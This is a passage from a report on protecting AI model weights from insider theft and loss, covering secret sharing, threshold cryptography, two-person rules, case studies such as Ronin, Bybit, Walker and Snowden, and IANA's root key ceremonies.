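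The more serious limit is that splitting the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted, as on a disk, a backup tape or a drive in transit. The machines that serve customers have to hold the weights in decrypted form, and an insider who can read one machine's memory doesn't need any shares. Splitting the key therefore suits backups, retired models and models awaiting release much better than it suits the model customers are using today. In principle, a model can run while its weights remain in shares, and a later section looks at the overhead.

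### Holders and owners who lie

Shamir's proof covers holders who are curious, but not holders who lie about their shares. Suppose holder 3 hands in 14 instead of 15. Combined with holder 1's share, this gives a secret of 3 instead of 11, and holder 1 can't tell that it's wrong until somebody tries it on the safe. Worse, if holder 1 tells him the result, holder 3 can work out the real secret because he knows how he altered his share, while holder 1 is left with a false one.

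If holder 2 joins in, the three points no longer lie on a line, so everyone can see that something is wrong. They can't tell who lied, because any two of the points lie on some line. Krawczyk's remedy attaches a short cryptographic fingerprint to each share at the start, so the others can recognise and discard a false one. This works only if most of the holders are honest. There must be enough honest holders to reach the threshold without the liars, and too few liars to reach it by themselves.

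The person who creates the shares can also cheat or make a mistake. If an engineer hands out five numbers that don't lie on the same curve, the holders may lock them away for years and discover the problem only when they need the key. Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check his share when he receives it. *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) describes the best-known method.

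Feldman's check relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction only. On a very large clock, a computer can quickly raise a number to a given power, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to work out the power from the result. The owner publishes one such result for the secret and one for the slope. For example, on a small clock with 103 hours and with 8 as the base, she publishes 8¹¹, which is 23, for the secret, 11, and 8⁷, which is 72, for the slope, 7.

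Holder 2's share is 8, so he computes 8⁸ and gets 61. He then takes the published 23 and multiplies it by 72 twice, once for each step along the line, and also gets 61. His share must therefore be on the line that the owner committed to. If she had given him 9 by mistake, he would have got 76 and known at once. (The two clocks fit together because the powers of 8 repeat after 17 steps.)

Anyone could find the secret on such a small clock by trying 17 powers. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, or similar arithmetic on curves. The published values still determine the secret, and only the difficulty of the calculation hides it. Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* mixes extra random numbers into the published values so that they reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power the reader has. But an owner with enough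 computing power could then cheat in the check.

Most work on verifiable sharing assumes that the majority of participants are honest. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* gives a version with a security proof for groups in which most participants are dishonest. Colleagues in one company may need this protection, because if they all use the same network, one intruder could turn most of them into dishonest participants without their knowledge.

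Even with these checks, the owner has still seen the whole secret. If the secret is a cryptographic key, the holders can create it without an owner. Each holder picks a random number and splits it into verifiable shares for the others. The key is the sum of these numbers, which nobody has ever computed.

### Using a key without assembling it

Keeping a key hidden from everyone achieves little if its holders have to assemble it the first time they need it. In threshold cryptography, they use it jointly instead. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as a computation in which several parties do the work of an ordinary cryptographic algorithm "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". This removes the weakness in Shamir's cheque-signing machine, which briefly holds the whole key when it signs.

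The small clock shows why this is possible. Some encryption systems decrypt a message by raising a number to a secret power. Suppose the secret power is 11, and two holders have shares of 5 and 6, which add up to 11. To raise 8 to the power 11 on the 103-hour clock, one holder computes 8⁵ = 14 and the other computes 8⁶ = 9. Anyone can then multiply the two results to get 126, which is 23 on the clock, the same as 8¹¹. Neither holder has revealed his share, and on a clock of realistic size nobody could work it out from his result. With Shamir's shares, the holders first adjust their shares by known factors and then do the same thing, so any k of them can take part.

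Holders can also sign documents jointly. Brandão and Peralta require these threshold signatures to be interchangeable with ordinary ones, so a recipient can check them with standard software.

For model weights, joint decryption protects the key better than it protects the file. A thief who breaks into one holder's computer doesn't find the key, and waiting there won't help him because the holders never assemble it. But some machine has to receive the decrypted output, which is either the weights or a smaller key that unlocks them. Joint signing doesn't have this problem because its output, a signature, isn't secret. A company could set up its servers to load weights only when three of five holders have signed the order.

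NIST, the US standards agency, is still at an early stage with these methods. It has not finalised its August 2022 draft notes on one family of joint signatures. Its call for proposals, published on 20 January 2026, is meant to build a public collection of designs, code and measurements. That collection could inform later recommendations, but the call itself is not a standard.

Teams must present a preview before submitting a full package. In January, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) announced preview rounds for January, April and June, with packages due in October. But the second round took place in July and the third in September and October. By late November 2026, NIST had received 60 previews across the three rounds but had not confirmed the deadlines for packages. The proposals include joint versions of standard signatures, newer signatures designed to resist quantum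 computers, and AES, the standard method for encrypting files. For now, a company that wants threshold cryptography has to choose a design without a NIST standard.

### Two thefts from people who shared control

The security proofs show that the secret is safe if fewer than k holders are corrupt. They don't address whether an attacker would have to corrupt the holders one at a time, or whether an honest holder understands what he is approving. Two large cryptocurrency thefts, both of which the FBI attributed to North Korea, depended on these questions. In both cases each signer had his own complete key instead of a share of a common one, and the system checked the number of signatures, but the thieves would have succeeded against shares too.

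In 2022, Ronin, a payment network for the online game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine computers to approve a withdrawal. Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine, so a thief needed fewer than the five holders counted in the first section. Attackers tricked one Sky Mavis employee and used his access to the company's systems to reach all four.

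The attackers got the fifth signature through the Axie DAO, an organisation that ran another validator. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attackers used it in March 2022. Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could produce all five signatures, so the five-of-nine rule in effect required only one party.

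The thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) valued the total at around $622 million. Sky Mavis didn't notice for six days, because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Afterwards it increased the number of validators to 11 and set a long-term goal of more than 100. Adding validators will help only if different organisations run them and none can sign for another. A company that split a key among five engineers but stored all five shares in the same password manager would have the same problem as Ronin.

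On 21 February 2025, thieves robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, without taking over any signer's key. Staff were making a routine transfer out of an offline wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the wallet required at least three signatures, and S&P Global (2025) adds that the signers were senior staff. They used approval software from another company, Safe. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's account and altered what the software displayed to Bybit. The signers saw the transfer they expected, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet, which the attackers then emptied. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

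Bybit (2025) emphasised that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The company had an interest in saying so, but Rivas and colleagues, in an independent analysis, also place the tampering in Safe's software.

It is less clear how much the signers are to blame. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that they approved the transaction without checking the full details on the separate hardware devices that hold their signing keys. But Rivas and colleagues point out that the details were hard for people to read, and that the false transaction looked much like the real one. When signers can't read what they are approving, three give little more protection than one, and a fourth would probably have signed too.

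If several people must approve requests involving an AI company's weights and they all read those requests on the same internal web page, an attacker who can change the page can show all of them a harmless request. At least one approver needs a separate way to see what the system is going to do, such as a device that works out the weights' destination from the command itself.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends independent checks of this kind, a simulation before signing and a delay on large withdrawals. A delay would be even more valuable for model weights than for money, because nobody can freeze a copy of a file on a thief's disk. Investigators did recover or freeze $40 million of the stolen cryptocurrency, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

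## How do two-person rules work, and how well do they hold up?

The thieves at Ronin and Bybit got past rules that required a minimum number of signatures. Armed forces use an older kind of rule that requires two people to be in the same room, and the US military has a very strict version for nuclear weapons.

### The rule for nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to prevent a person alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts from making a mistake or doing something forbidden. Each unit that handles the weapons must mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

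Under the U.S. Air Force's two-person rule, both people must know the task's safety and security requirements, have completed training, and be able to detect promptly when something is wrong, so a guard who can't tell whether a technician is disconnecting the right cable doesn't count as the second person.

Both must also hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. The Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices (1985) explained in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* that a commander reviews each person's records, certifies him as fit for the work, and then keeps checking for signs that he no longer is. The two-person rule protects against one untrustworthy person, and the screening reduces the chance that both are.

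In missile silos, the equipment helps enforce the rule. The launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The second officer therefore has to act, not just watch. This guards against inattention, because a half-asleep officer who might miss a colleague's wrong move still won't turn a key by accident.

The rule has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or the security of the weapon. The Air Force says war exercises don't qualify. The exception has to be narrow, because anyone who can declare an emergency can suspend the rule.

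In 1996 the Department of Defense also told its units to let no more people work on nuclear weapons than the work requires. The two-person rule works against this aim because it requires more authorised staff. All these documents show what the military requires, but not how closely its crews comply.

### John Walker and the Navy's keys

Cryptographic keys and model weights are easier to steal than a warhead, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

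John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997). His friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist, continued the spying until 1984. A Soviet defector told the FBI that the material had allowed the KGB to decipher more than a million messages, a figure Smith thinks is probably far too low. The Navy's own controls did not catch them, and according to Station HYPO, a naval history site, the ring lasted 17 years, until Walker's ex-wife went to the FBI.

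Laura Heath, an Army major, studied the case in her 2005 master's thesis. She asked why the system had been "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*). Part of her answer, reproduced in Whitecaps' *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005), is that far too many people had access to the keys and that the Navy's audits could not detect copying, even in theory. An auditor counting the key lists in a safe would still find them all there after a sailor had photographed them.

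Smith is less critical of the system and argues that the official procedures for handling keys would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. Unkenholz (1989), in *Command and Control Security*, likewise blames the administration of personnel security, not the cipher equipment. Better background checks might well have kept Walker away from the keys. But Heath's point about audits holds even when everyone except the thief follows the rules. It is the best argument for a second person, because an organisation that can't detect copying afterwards needs somebody else there when it happens.

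The Navy first responded by announcing random briefcase checks and cuts in the number of people with access, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported in June 1985. That month, the defence secretary set up a commission on security policy because of the arrests. It recommended that nobody work alone in areas with Top Secret material, although the heads of military departments and agencies could grant waivers. It also wanted tighter control of copying machines, and suggested requiring two people whenever someone copied a classified document.

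After Walker's arrest, cryptographic materials required two-person control and the Navy divided everyone who handled them into two groups, according to a Navy veteran who commented on the computer security blog Schneier on Security (2005). He remembered the change as "a scheduling nightmare". A blog comment is weak evidence, but this one fits the later manuals. A U.S. Air Force instruction applies "two-person integrity" to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. The Navy text *Two-Person Integrity* requires two locking devices and a physical barrier on the machine that uses the key, in addition to the two locks on the safe. Model weights also need protection while a machine is running them.

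Under the two-person rule, Walker would have needed a shipmate to help him or look away each time he copied a key. He did recruit his brother, his son and Whitworth, but he knew them well and had chosen them himself. A duty roster would have given him partners he hadn't chosen, any of whom might have reported him. If the roster also changed often, he would have had to corrupt several people.

The commission found that many parts of the department neither followed nor enforced an existing two-person rule, which required two witnesses to sign a certificate whenever someone destroyed a Top Secret document. A busy colleague can sign a form without watching the destruction. A two-person rule is harder to neglect when it relies on a safe with two combination locks, because the safe stays shut until the second person comes.

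### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 an insider similarly betrayed the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had spent months copying secret files and gave some of them to journalists. He had been a system administrator. Because system administrators maintain an organisation's computers, they can access far more files than they need to read.

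That June the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that he would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. emptywheel's *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016) also lists a requirement that two people be present as one of the changes after the leak. The NSA drew up 40 security measures in all, called "Secure the Net", and Congress asked for an audit.

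*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2016) examined seven of the 40 initiatives. The auditors picked those seven as especially important and visited four sites between January and July 2016.

| Measure | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different access | Done |
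| Count the administrators and remove access from those who didn't need it | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done, and the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not done, and the number rose |

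Government Executive (2017) listed the two-person measure among those the agency had implemented, but the Department of Defense Inspector General's auditors considered it incomplete. At three of the four sites, they found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the protected rooms. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. Even if two people entered together as required, one could open a rack while the other was busy.

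The measure also covered less than Alexander had promised, because it controlled who could enter a room, and administrators can do most of their work by typing commands from elsewhere. One of the other 33 measures may have required a second person for commands, but the public version of the audit blacks out most of them.

The NSA's attempts to reduce access show how hard it can be to establish who the insiders are. Before the leak, the agency didn't know how many people had privileged access. Officials said they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. They removed some users' access, made them reapply for it, and reported the result as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily. The list of people who could use removable media had become corrupted, so the agency made everyone reapply and compared the number of applications with an estimate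 it couldn't support. A two-person rule depends on lists like these because the second person must be authorised.

By June 2015 the NSA had told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The auditors found that some of those had been only partly complete. The agency replied that it had been acting urgently, that it considered its progress "a good news story", and that nobody could eliminate all insider risk. The auditors agreed that some risk would always remain and that the circumstances had called for quick action. But the agency had had three years by then. Motherboard points to another contractor, Hal Martin, whom the government accused of taking terabytes of NSA data on paper and in digital form. It is unclear whether he was on either list.

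### The rule in software

Software can apply the rule to the commands themselves. Adkins, Beyer, Blankinship and colleagues (2020) describe multi-party authorization in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by engineers at Google. Suppose an engineer needs to copy a protected file to a new server. In a careful version of the system:

1. *She makes a request.* She has no power to run the command herself, so she submits the exact command and gives a reason.
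2. *A colleague reviews it.* He understands the system and isn't working on the same task. He reads the command as well as her description of it.
3. *He approves it from a separate device.* He confirms on a phone or a hardware key, so that someone who controls his computer can't approve in his name.
4. *The system grants access for a limited time.* The permission covers this command only and expires after, say, an hour.
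5. *The system keeps a log.* It records who asked, who approved and what ran, in a place that neither of them can edit.

The approval has to be tied to the exact command. If the colleague approves "server maintenance" in general, or if the engineer can edit the command afterwards, she can get permission for one thing and do another. Adkins and colleagues prefer narrow approvals for this reason, although they accept that broad ones are useful in emergencies. The system also has to cover every route to the file, because otherwise an engineer who still has an old administrator account can use it without asking anyone.

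Adkins and colleagues expect the second person to catch honest mistakes and the log to help investigators. They also expect that the rule may deter a dishonest employee and will make an outsider's attack harder, because the attacker must either compromise another person or write a request that will pass review.

Compromising a second person may not take much extra work, however. Employees of a large company tend to use similar computers, all managed by the same department, so an attacker who has found a way into one can often get into another the same way. He can then make the request from the engineer's computer and approve it from her colleague's without either of them knowing.

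Google's engineers describe requiring an extra approval from a separate, well-protected phone, which they call three-factor authorization. If the phone belongs to the engineer who made the request, the approval confirms only that she made it. This stops an intruder on her computer but not a dishonest engineer, so a company worried about both needs a colleague's approval as well as the separate phone.

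Most companies also need a way to bypass the rule when a service has failed and nobody is available to approve the repair. Engineers call this "breakglass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. It resembles the Air Force's exception, and it is reasonably safe if using it immediately alerts people who will investigate. But a thief may have finished copying a file by the time the alert arrives. If the theft of a file can't be undone, breakglass access should let engineers restart a service but not export that file.

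### Does the second person notice?

Hospitals have tested second checks more thoroughly than computer companies have. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. If each nurse misses one error in ten and they check independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if the second nurse simply trusts the first, the pair will still miss about one in ten.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) describes a trial in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. The researchers planted a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug. In the single-check group, 9% caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong vial, compared with 33% and 100% in the double-check group. The trial was small enough that the improvement on the dose could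 be due to chance. Two thirds of the double-check group still missed the wrong dose, probably because nurses have to redo a calculation to find it but can spot a wrong vial by reading the label.

Results from real hospital wards are less encouraging. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* and rated only three as good quality. Of these, one found fewer errors with double checks, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy.

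*Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) may explain why. Observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of them, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks were independent. In 3,296 cases, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence her, such as the answer she was supposed to find. These mandatory checks had no detectable effect on errors, and double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes.

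When a double check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of the doses, and those doses had fewer errors. The nurses may have paid more attention because they were unsure about something. The doses may also have differed in other ways, since nobody chose at random which ones to check.

An approver who receives a request headed "routine backup, please approve" is in much the same position as the second nurse. He would do better to work out for himself what the command copies and where the copy goes, then compare this with the stated reason. He also needs to receive few enough requests to have time for this.

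The hospital figures probably overstate how often a second person would catch a thief, because a thief, unlike a nurse making a mistake, tries to make the request look normal. But a two-person rule may also deter theft, which the medical studies can't measure because accidental errors can't be deterred. An employee who is thinking of stealing may give up because a colleague might read the request properly, even if the colleague usually doesn't.

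### When both people gain

A second person may also notice and say nothing. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested this in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* with a dice game. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled a die in private and reported a number. If the two reported numbers matched, both players earned money, and higher numbers paid more.

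Honest pairs would match one time in six, or about 17%, but the players reported a match 81.5% of the time. They lied less when one of them had less to gain from it.

Jan Schikora (2011) tested the two-person rule more directly in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*. "Four-eyes principle" is a common European name for requiring two people to approve a decision. In his experiment, some participants played officials who could take a bribe at other people's expense. Officials who decided in pairs were more corrupt than those who decided alone. The pairs' messages suggest that this was because arguments about profit tended to crowd out concern for the people who would be harmed.

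Neither experiment is much like stealing a company's most valuable file. The players risked no punishment, and the experimenter gave them a partner who would gain from cheating. In the dice game, the second player could cheat without discussing it, by repeating the number he had seen. A real thief has to find an accomplice, and he exposes himself as soon as he asks. The person he asks could go to prison for helping, and might earn the company's gratitude by reporting him instead.

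The experiments are a better guide to a more ordinary problem, in which two engineers who approve each other's requests all day both save time by not reading them. They don't need to agree on this, and neither thinks of it as corruption. If one later decides to steal, the other will approve the request out of habit. A company can make this less likely by having software choose the approver at random and by occasionally sending a request that any careful reader would refuse.

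### Can a second person make things worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Guards may work less carefully because they expect others to catch what they miss, which Sagan calls social shirking. A single weakness may also defeat all the guards at once. The site's managers may take more risks because they believe the site is well protected. And every new guard is another insider who might help a thief.

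The evidence on shirking and shared weaknesses is fairly strong. The nurses who told each other the answer were relying on each other in the way Sagan describes, and an attacker who can break into two similar computers is using a weakness they share. The effect of extra insiders is harder to judge. If a site hires more guards and any of them can open the gate alone, each one adds to the danger. Under a two-person rule, a new employee can do nothing alone as long as the rule works, so the danger depends on how often the rule fails.

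Some invented figures show how the two effects compare. Suppose five engineers can each copy a model's weights alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal them in a given year, so the company's risk of theft is about 0.5% a year. The company then introduces a two-person rule and authorises 12 people so that somebody is always available to approve. If the second person fails to stop a thief one time in five, the risk falls to about 0.24%. If the failure rate is above five in 12, the company would have been safer with five engineers and no rule.

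The calculation leaves out deterrence, which would help the company. A thief who needs a colleague has to recruit him, trick him or take over his account, and each of these carries risks that a thief copying a file alone doesn't face. Walker and Snowden each did a great deal of damage without having to take those risks. Nobody knows how many thefts the rule has prevented, because people who decide not to steal don't report that decision.

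The number of authorised people is easier to control. A company that already has 40 engineers with standing access can introduce the rule without adding anyone. It can choose 12 of them, require two of the 12 for every copy, and remove the other 28 engineers' access.

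## What happens when a holder dies, leaves or loses a share?

Measures that protect a secret from leaking tend to increase the risk of losing it. If a company splits a key between two directors, the key is gone if either of them dies or throws away the phone that holds his half. A company that lets any two of 12 engineers approve a copy of its model, however, can manage without one of them.

### The odds of a leak and of a loss

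Suppose that in a given year, each holder has a 2% chance of betraying the secret and a 5% chance of losing his share through death, departure or carelessness, independently of the other holders. These figures are only illustrative, but they allow a comparison.

The last two columns add the risk of a plane crash. They assume that all the holders fly to a meeting once a year and that each flight has a one in a thousand chance of crashing. Real airliners are far safer, but the effect of a realistic figure would be too small to see in the table.

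| Arrangement | Leak | Loss, nobody flies | Loss, all on one plane | Loss, separate planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | 3.96% | 0.25% | 0.35% | 0.26% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.04% | 9.75% | 9.84% | 9.93% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.73% | 0.82% | 0.75% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 0.22% | 0.12% |

With 1-of-2, the secret stays safe only if both holders are loyal, so the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98². The owner loses it only if both holders do, which has a chance of 0.05². With 2-of-2 it is the other way round. For any threshold, if p is the chance of betrayal and q the chance of loss:

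leak = the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from k to n

loss = the sum of C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from n − k + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. With 2-of-3, for example, the secret leaks if any one of the three possible pairs betrays it or if all three holders do, so the chance of a leak is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%.

Adding holders can reduce the risks of both a leak and a loss, and 3-of-5 has a lower risk of each than any other row in the table. The owner still has to choose a threshold, because requiring four of the five lowers the chance of a leak to below one in a million but raises the chance of a loss to 2.3%.

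Putting holders on separate planes slightly raises the risk of losing the secret with 2-of-2, as noted earlier. It helps most with 3-of-5, where the chance of a shared crash would nearly double a small risk. The same reasoning applies to a fire in an office where all the holders keep their shares, or a faulty update that wipes all their phones.

The table covers a single year and assumes that somebody replaces lost shares before the next year begins. Without replacements, losses accumulate, and the chance of losing a 3-of-5 secret over ten years is about 32%, compared with 1.2% with replacements. Replacing holders promptly therefore matters much more than how they travel.

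### Three ways to replace a holder

Under duplicate custody, the survivor can choose a successor and teach him the secret, as in one version of the Coca-Cola story. This needs no paperwork and no other copy. But a would-be thief has to win over only one person, who may be old, lonely or in debt. Nobody else can check whether the survivor remembered the secret correctly, and if he dies before teaching anyone, the secret is lost.

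Alternatively, an authority such as a board of directors can keep a sealed copy and use it to give a new holder access. The organisation can then survive the loss of every holder. But the authority has to decide whether each request is genuine, and a thief can make the same request as a holder who has lost his phone. Anyone who controls the authority can also open the copy without involving the holders.

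If the holders have shares, enough of them can jointly make a share for a newcomer without revealing the secret to the newcomer or each other. In the earlier example, the secret was 11 and the three holders had the shares 1, 8 and 15 on a clock with 17 hours. Suppose holder 3 dies and the other two want to give holder 4 the next point on the line. Holder 4's share is three times holder 2's minus twice holder 1's, which is 24 − 2 = 22, or 5 on the clock.

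Holders 1 and 2 can't tell holder 4 their shares, because he could then work out the secret. Instead, holder 1 picks a random number, say 4, and tells only holder 2. Holder 1 sends holder 4 the sum −2 + 4 = 2. Holder 2 sends him 24 − 4 = 20, which is 3 on the clock. Holder 4 adds the two numbers and gets 5, his new share, but learns nothing about their shares.

An impostor has to fool two people here, and if he succeeds he gets one share instead of the whole secret. But the method works only if enough holders survive to reach the threshold, so if holder 2 had died as well, holder 1 could have done nothing.

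Under all of these methods, departing holders still remember what they learned. Even if a company lets only two people at a time know the whole secret, the number who know it keeps growing as holders retire and are replaced. If each holder retires after ten years, eight people will have learned it after 30 years. The owner of a safe can change the combination, but a drinks company can't change its recipe without changing the drink. An AI company can re-encrypt its weights with a new key when a holder leaves, but the old key will still decrypt any old copy that somebody has taken.

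### Renewing the shares

Shares have the same problem. If holder 3 has left for a competitor instead of dying, his old share is still on the line, and he needs only one more to find the secret. In 1995 the cryptographers Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung published a remedy called proactive secret sharing. The holders regularly replace all their shares with new ones for the same secret, so the old shares stop working.

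To do this, the holders add a random line that passes through zero on the vertical axis. This changes the slope of the original line but not the secret. Each holder picks a random slope and sends every other holder the height of his line at that person's position. Suppose the slopes add up to 5:

- holder 1's share becomes 1 + 5 = 6
- holder 2's share becomes 8 + 10 = 18, which is 1 on the clock
- holder 3's share becomes 15 + 15 = 30, which is 13 on the clock

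Any two new shares still give 11. But if a thief copied holder 1's share before the change and holder 2's after it, both shares are 1, so the line through them is flat and gives him a secret of 1 instead of 11. The others exclude a departing holder by not sending him their numbers.

Renewal protects well against slow theft. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance each year of secretly copying any given holder's share. If any three of the five shares reveal the secret and the shares are never renewed, he has a 4.6% chance of collecting three within ten years. If the holders renew their shares every year, this falls to about 0.08%, because he must copy all three in the same year.

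The holders have to destroy their old shares and the numbers they exchanged. If three of them have computers that automatically keep backups, a thief can search the backups for three old shares from the same year. The holders also need the checks described earlier for verifiable sharing, because one false number could spoil somebody's new share. Renewal doesn't help against a disloyal holder who stays, since he receives a new share too.

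### An election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of its leadership election. Members voted for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November, according to Daily Friend's *human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025). They used Helios, an online system that encrypts votes. heise online's *WTF* explains that each trustee of a Helios election generates a public key and a private key, and must use the private key for the count.

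The IACR required all three of its trustees to decrypt the election result, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or decide the outcome. Two did their part, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key, in what the IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies him as Moti Yung, one of the four inventors of proactive secret sharing. Renewing the shares couldn't have saved the election, because two holders can't restore a missing share when all three are required.

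The IACR voided the election on 21 November and began a new one the same day, with the same candidates and voting open until 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee, and another cryptographer, Michel Abdalla, replaced him. The IACR also said it would require only two of the three keys in future and give trustees a written procedure.

With the illustrative odds above, going from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 reduces the yearly chance of a loss from 14.3% to 0.73%. The chance of a leak rises from 0.0008% to 0.12%, because two trustees can now read the votes. This seems worthwhile for an academic society. In a more bitter contest, requiring all three trustees would also give each one a veto, since anyone who disliked the likely result could delete his key and claim to have lost it.

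The mistake cost the IACR about a month, because its members could simply vote again.

### The internet's root key

When a computer looks up a web address, it can check digital signatures to confirm that the answer is genuine. The chain of signatures starts with one key, the root key signing key. IANA, which is run by an affiliate of the internet naming organisation ICANN, looks after this key. People sometimes say that seven people control the internet, a claim that IANA's head, Kim Davies, joked about in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). Like the Coca-Cola story, the claim simplifies a real arrangement.

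IANA keeps the key in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that use a key without releasing it. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the HSMs are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. IANA has two sites, East and West, each with everything needed to use the key. It usually holds four signing ceremonies a year, as listed in its *Root KSK Ceremonies*, and broadcasts them online.

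IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles:

- an administrator and a witness, who together open the safe room
- two safe controllers, who give access to the HSMs and the cards that activate them
- three of the site's seven crypto officers, whose physical keys open the deposit boxes containing the cards

The officers can't belong to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and the people in the room.

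IANA says that if 5% of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude would be less than one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%, or one in 266. Two people can fill each of the two safe controller roles, and requiring a dishonest person in both roles lowers the chance to about one in 28,000. Requiring a dishonest administrator and witness as well lowers it to below one in a million, if no more than three people can fill each role. But the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. Staff who work for the same employer may share a grievance or receive the same false instructions, which is a good reason to choose the officers from outside.

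Seven other outsiders hold recovery shares. If a site's HSMs fail, staff can restore the root key from encrypted backups in the site's safe once any five of the seven combine their shares to rebuild the decryption key. A thief with five shares would still need people who could reach the backups. The threshold is higher than for the officers, who have to meet several times a year. Recovery is rare, so a delay in assembling five people matters less.

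IANA also has a travel rule that is better designed than Coca-Cola's flight rule. Several people must carry temporary recovery shares between sites, so that no courier can reassemble the key alone. If staff lose track of a package containing a new root key, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

The holders change quite often. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers and seven recovery-share holders, of whom only four have served since the system began in 2010. Another 12 people are backups. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, held a recovery share until he died in 2021, and David Lawrence replaced him in 2022. Between those dates, the other six holders could still have recovered the key, since they needed only five shares. IANA replaced two more share holders and reissued the cards in April 2024. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) records the replacement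 of two officers at the western site, in El Segundo, California.

Each share holder must prove once a year that he still has his share. Without this check, three holders could lose theirs over a decade and nobody would notice until a recovery. IANA also requires emergency procedures in case too few people can attend a ceremony. In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most international travel, it changed its policy to allow extra signatures in advance if staff doubted they could hold the next ceremonies. IANA has to guard these signatures until shortly before their date, but it doesn't need the holders to come back.

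If IANA lost the root key altogether, it could make another. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) says existing signatures would last at least 33 days from the ceremony at which staff discovered the loss. Staff would create a new key within 48 hours and give the internet's operators at least 30 days to install it. Any server that checks signatures would stop working if the new key wasn't installed on it in time.

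A planned change takes much longer. IANA generated the current key in April 2024 and began signing with it two and a half years later, on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the switch went as planned, although some systems had problems, and that IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

### Losing the key to a model

A company that loses a model's weights has to train the model again, and even then it won't get exactly the same weights. It can't call another vote or generate new weights in 48 hours.
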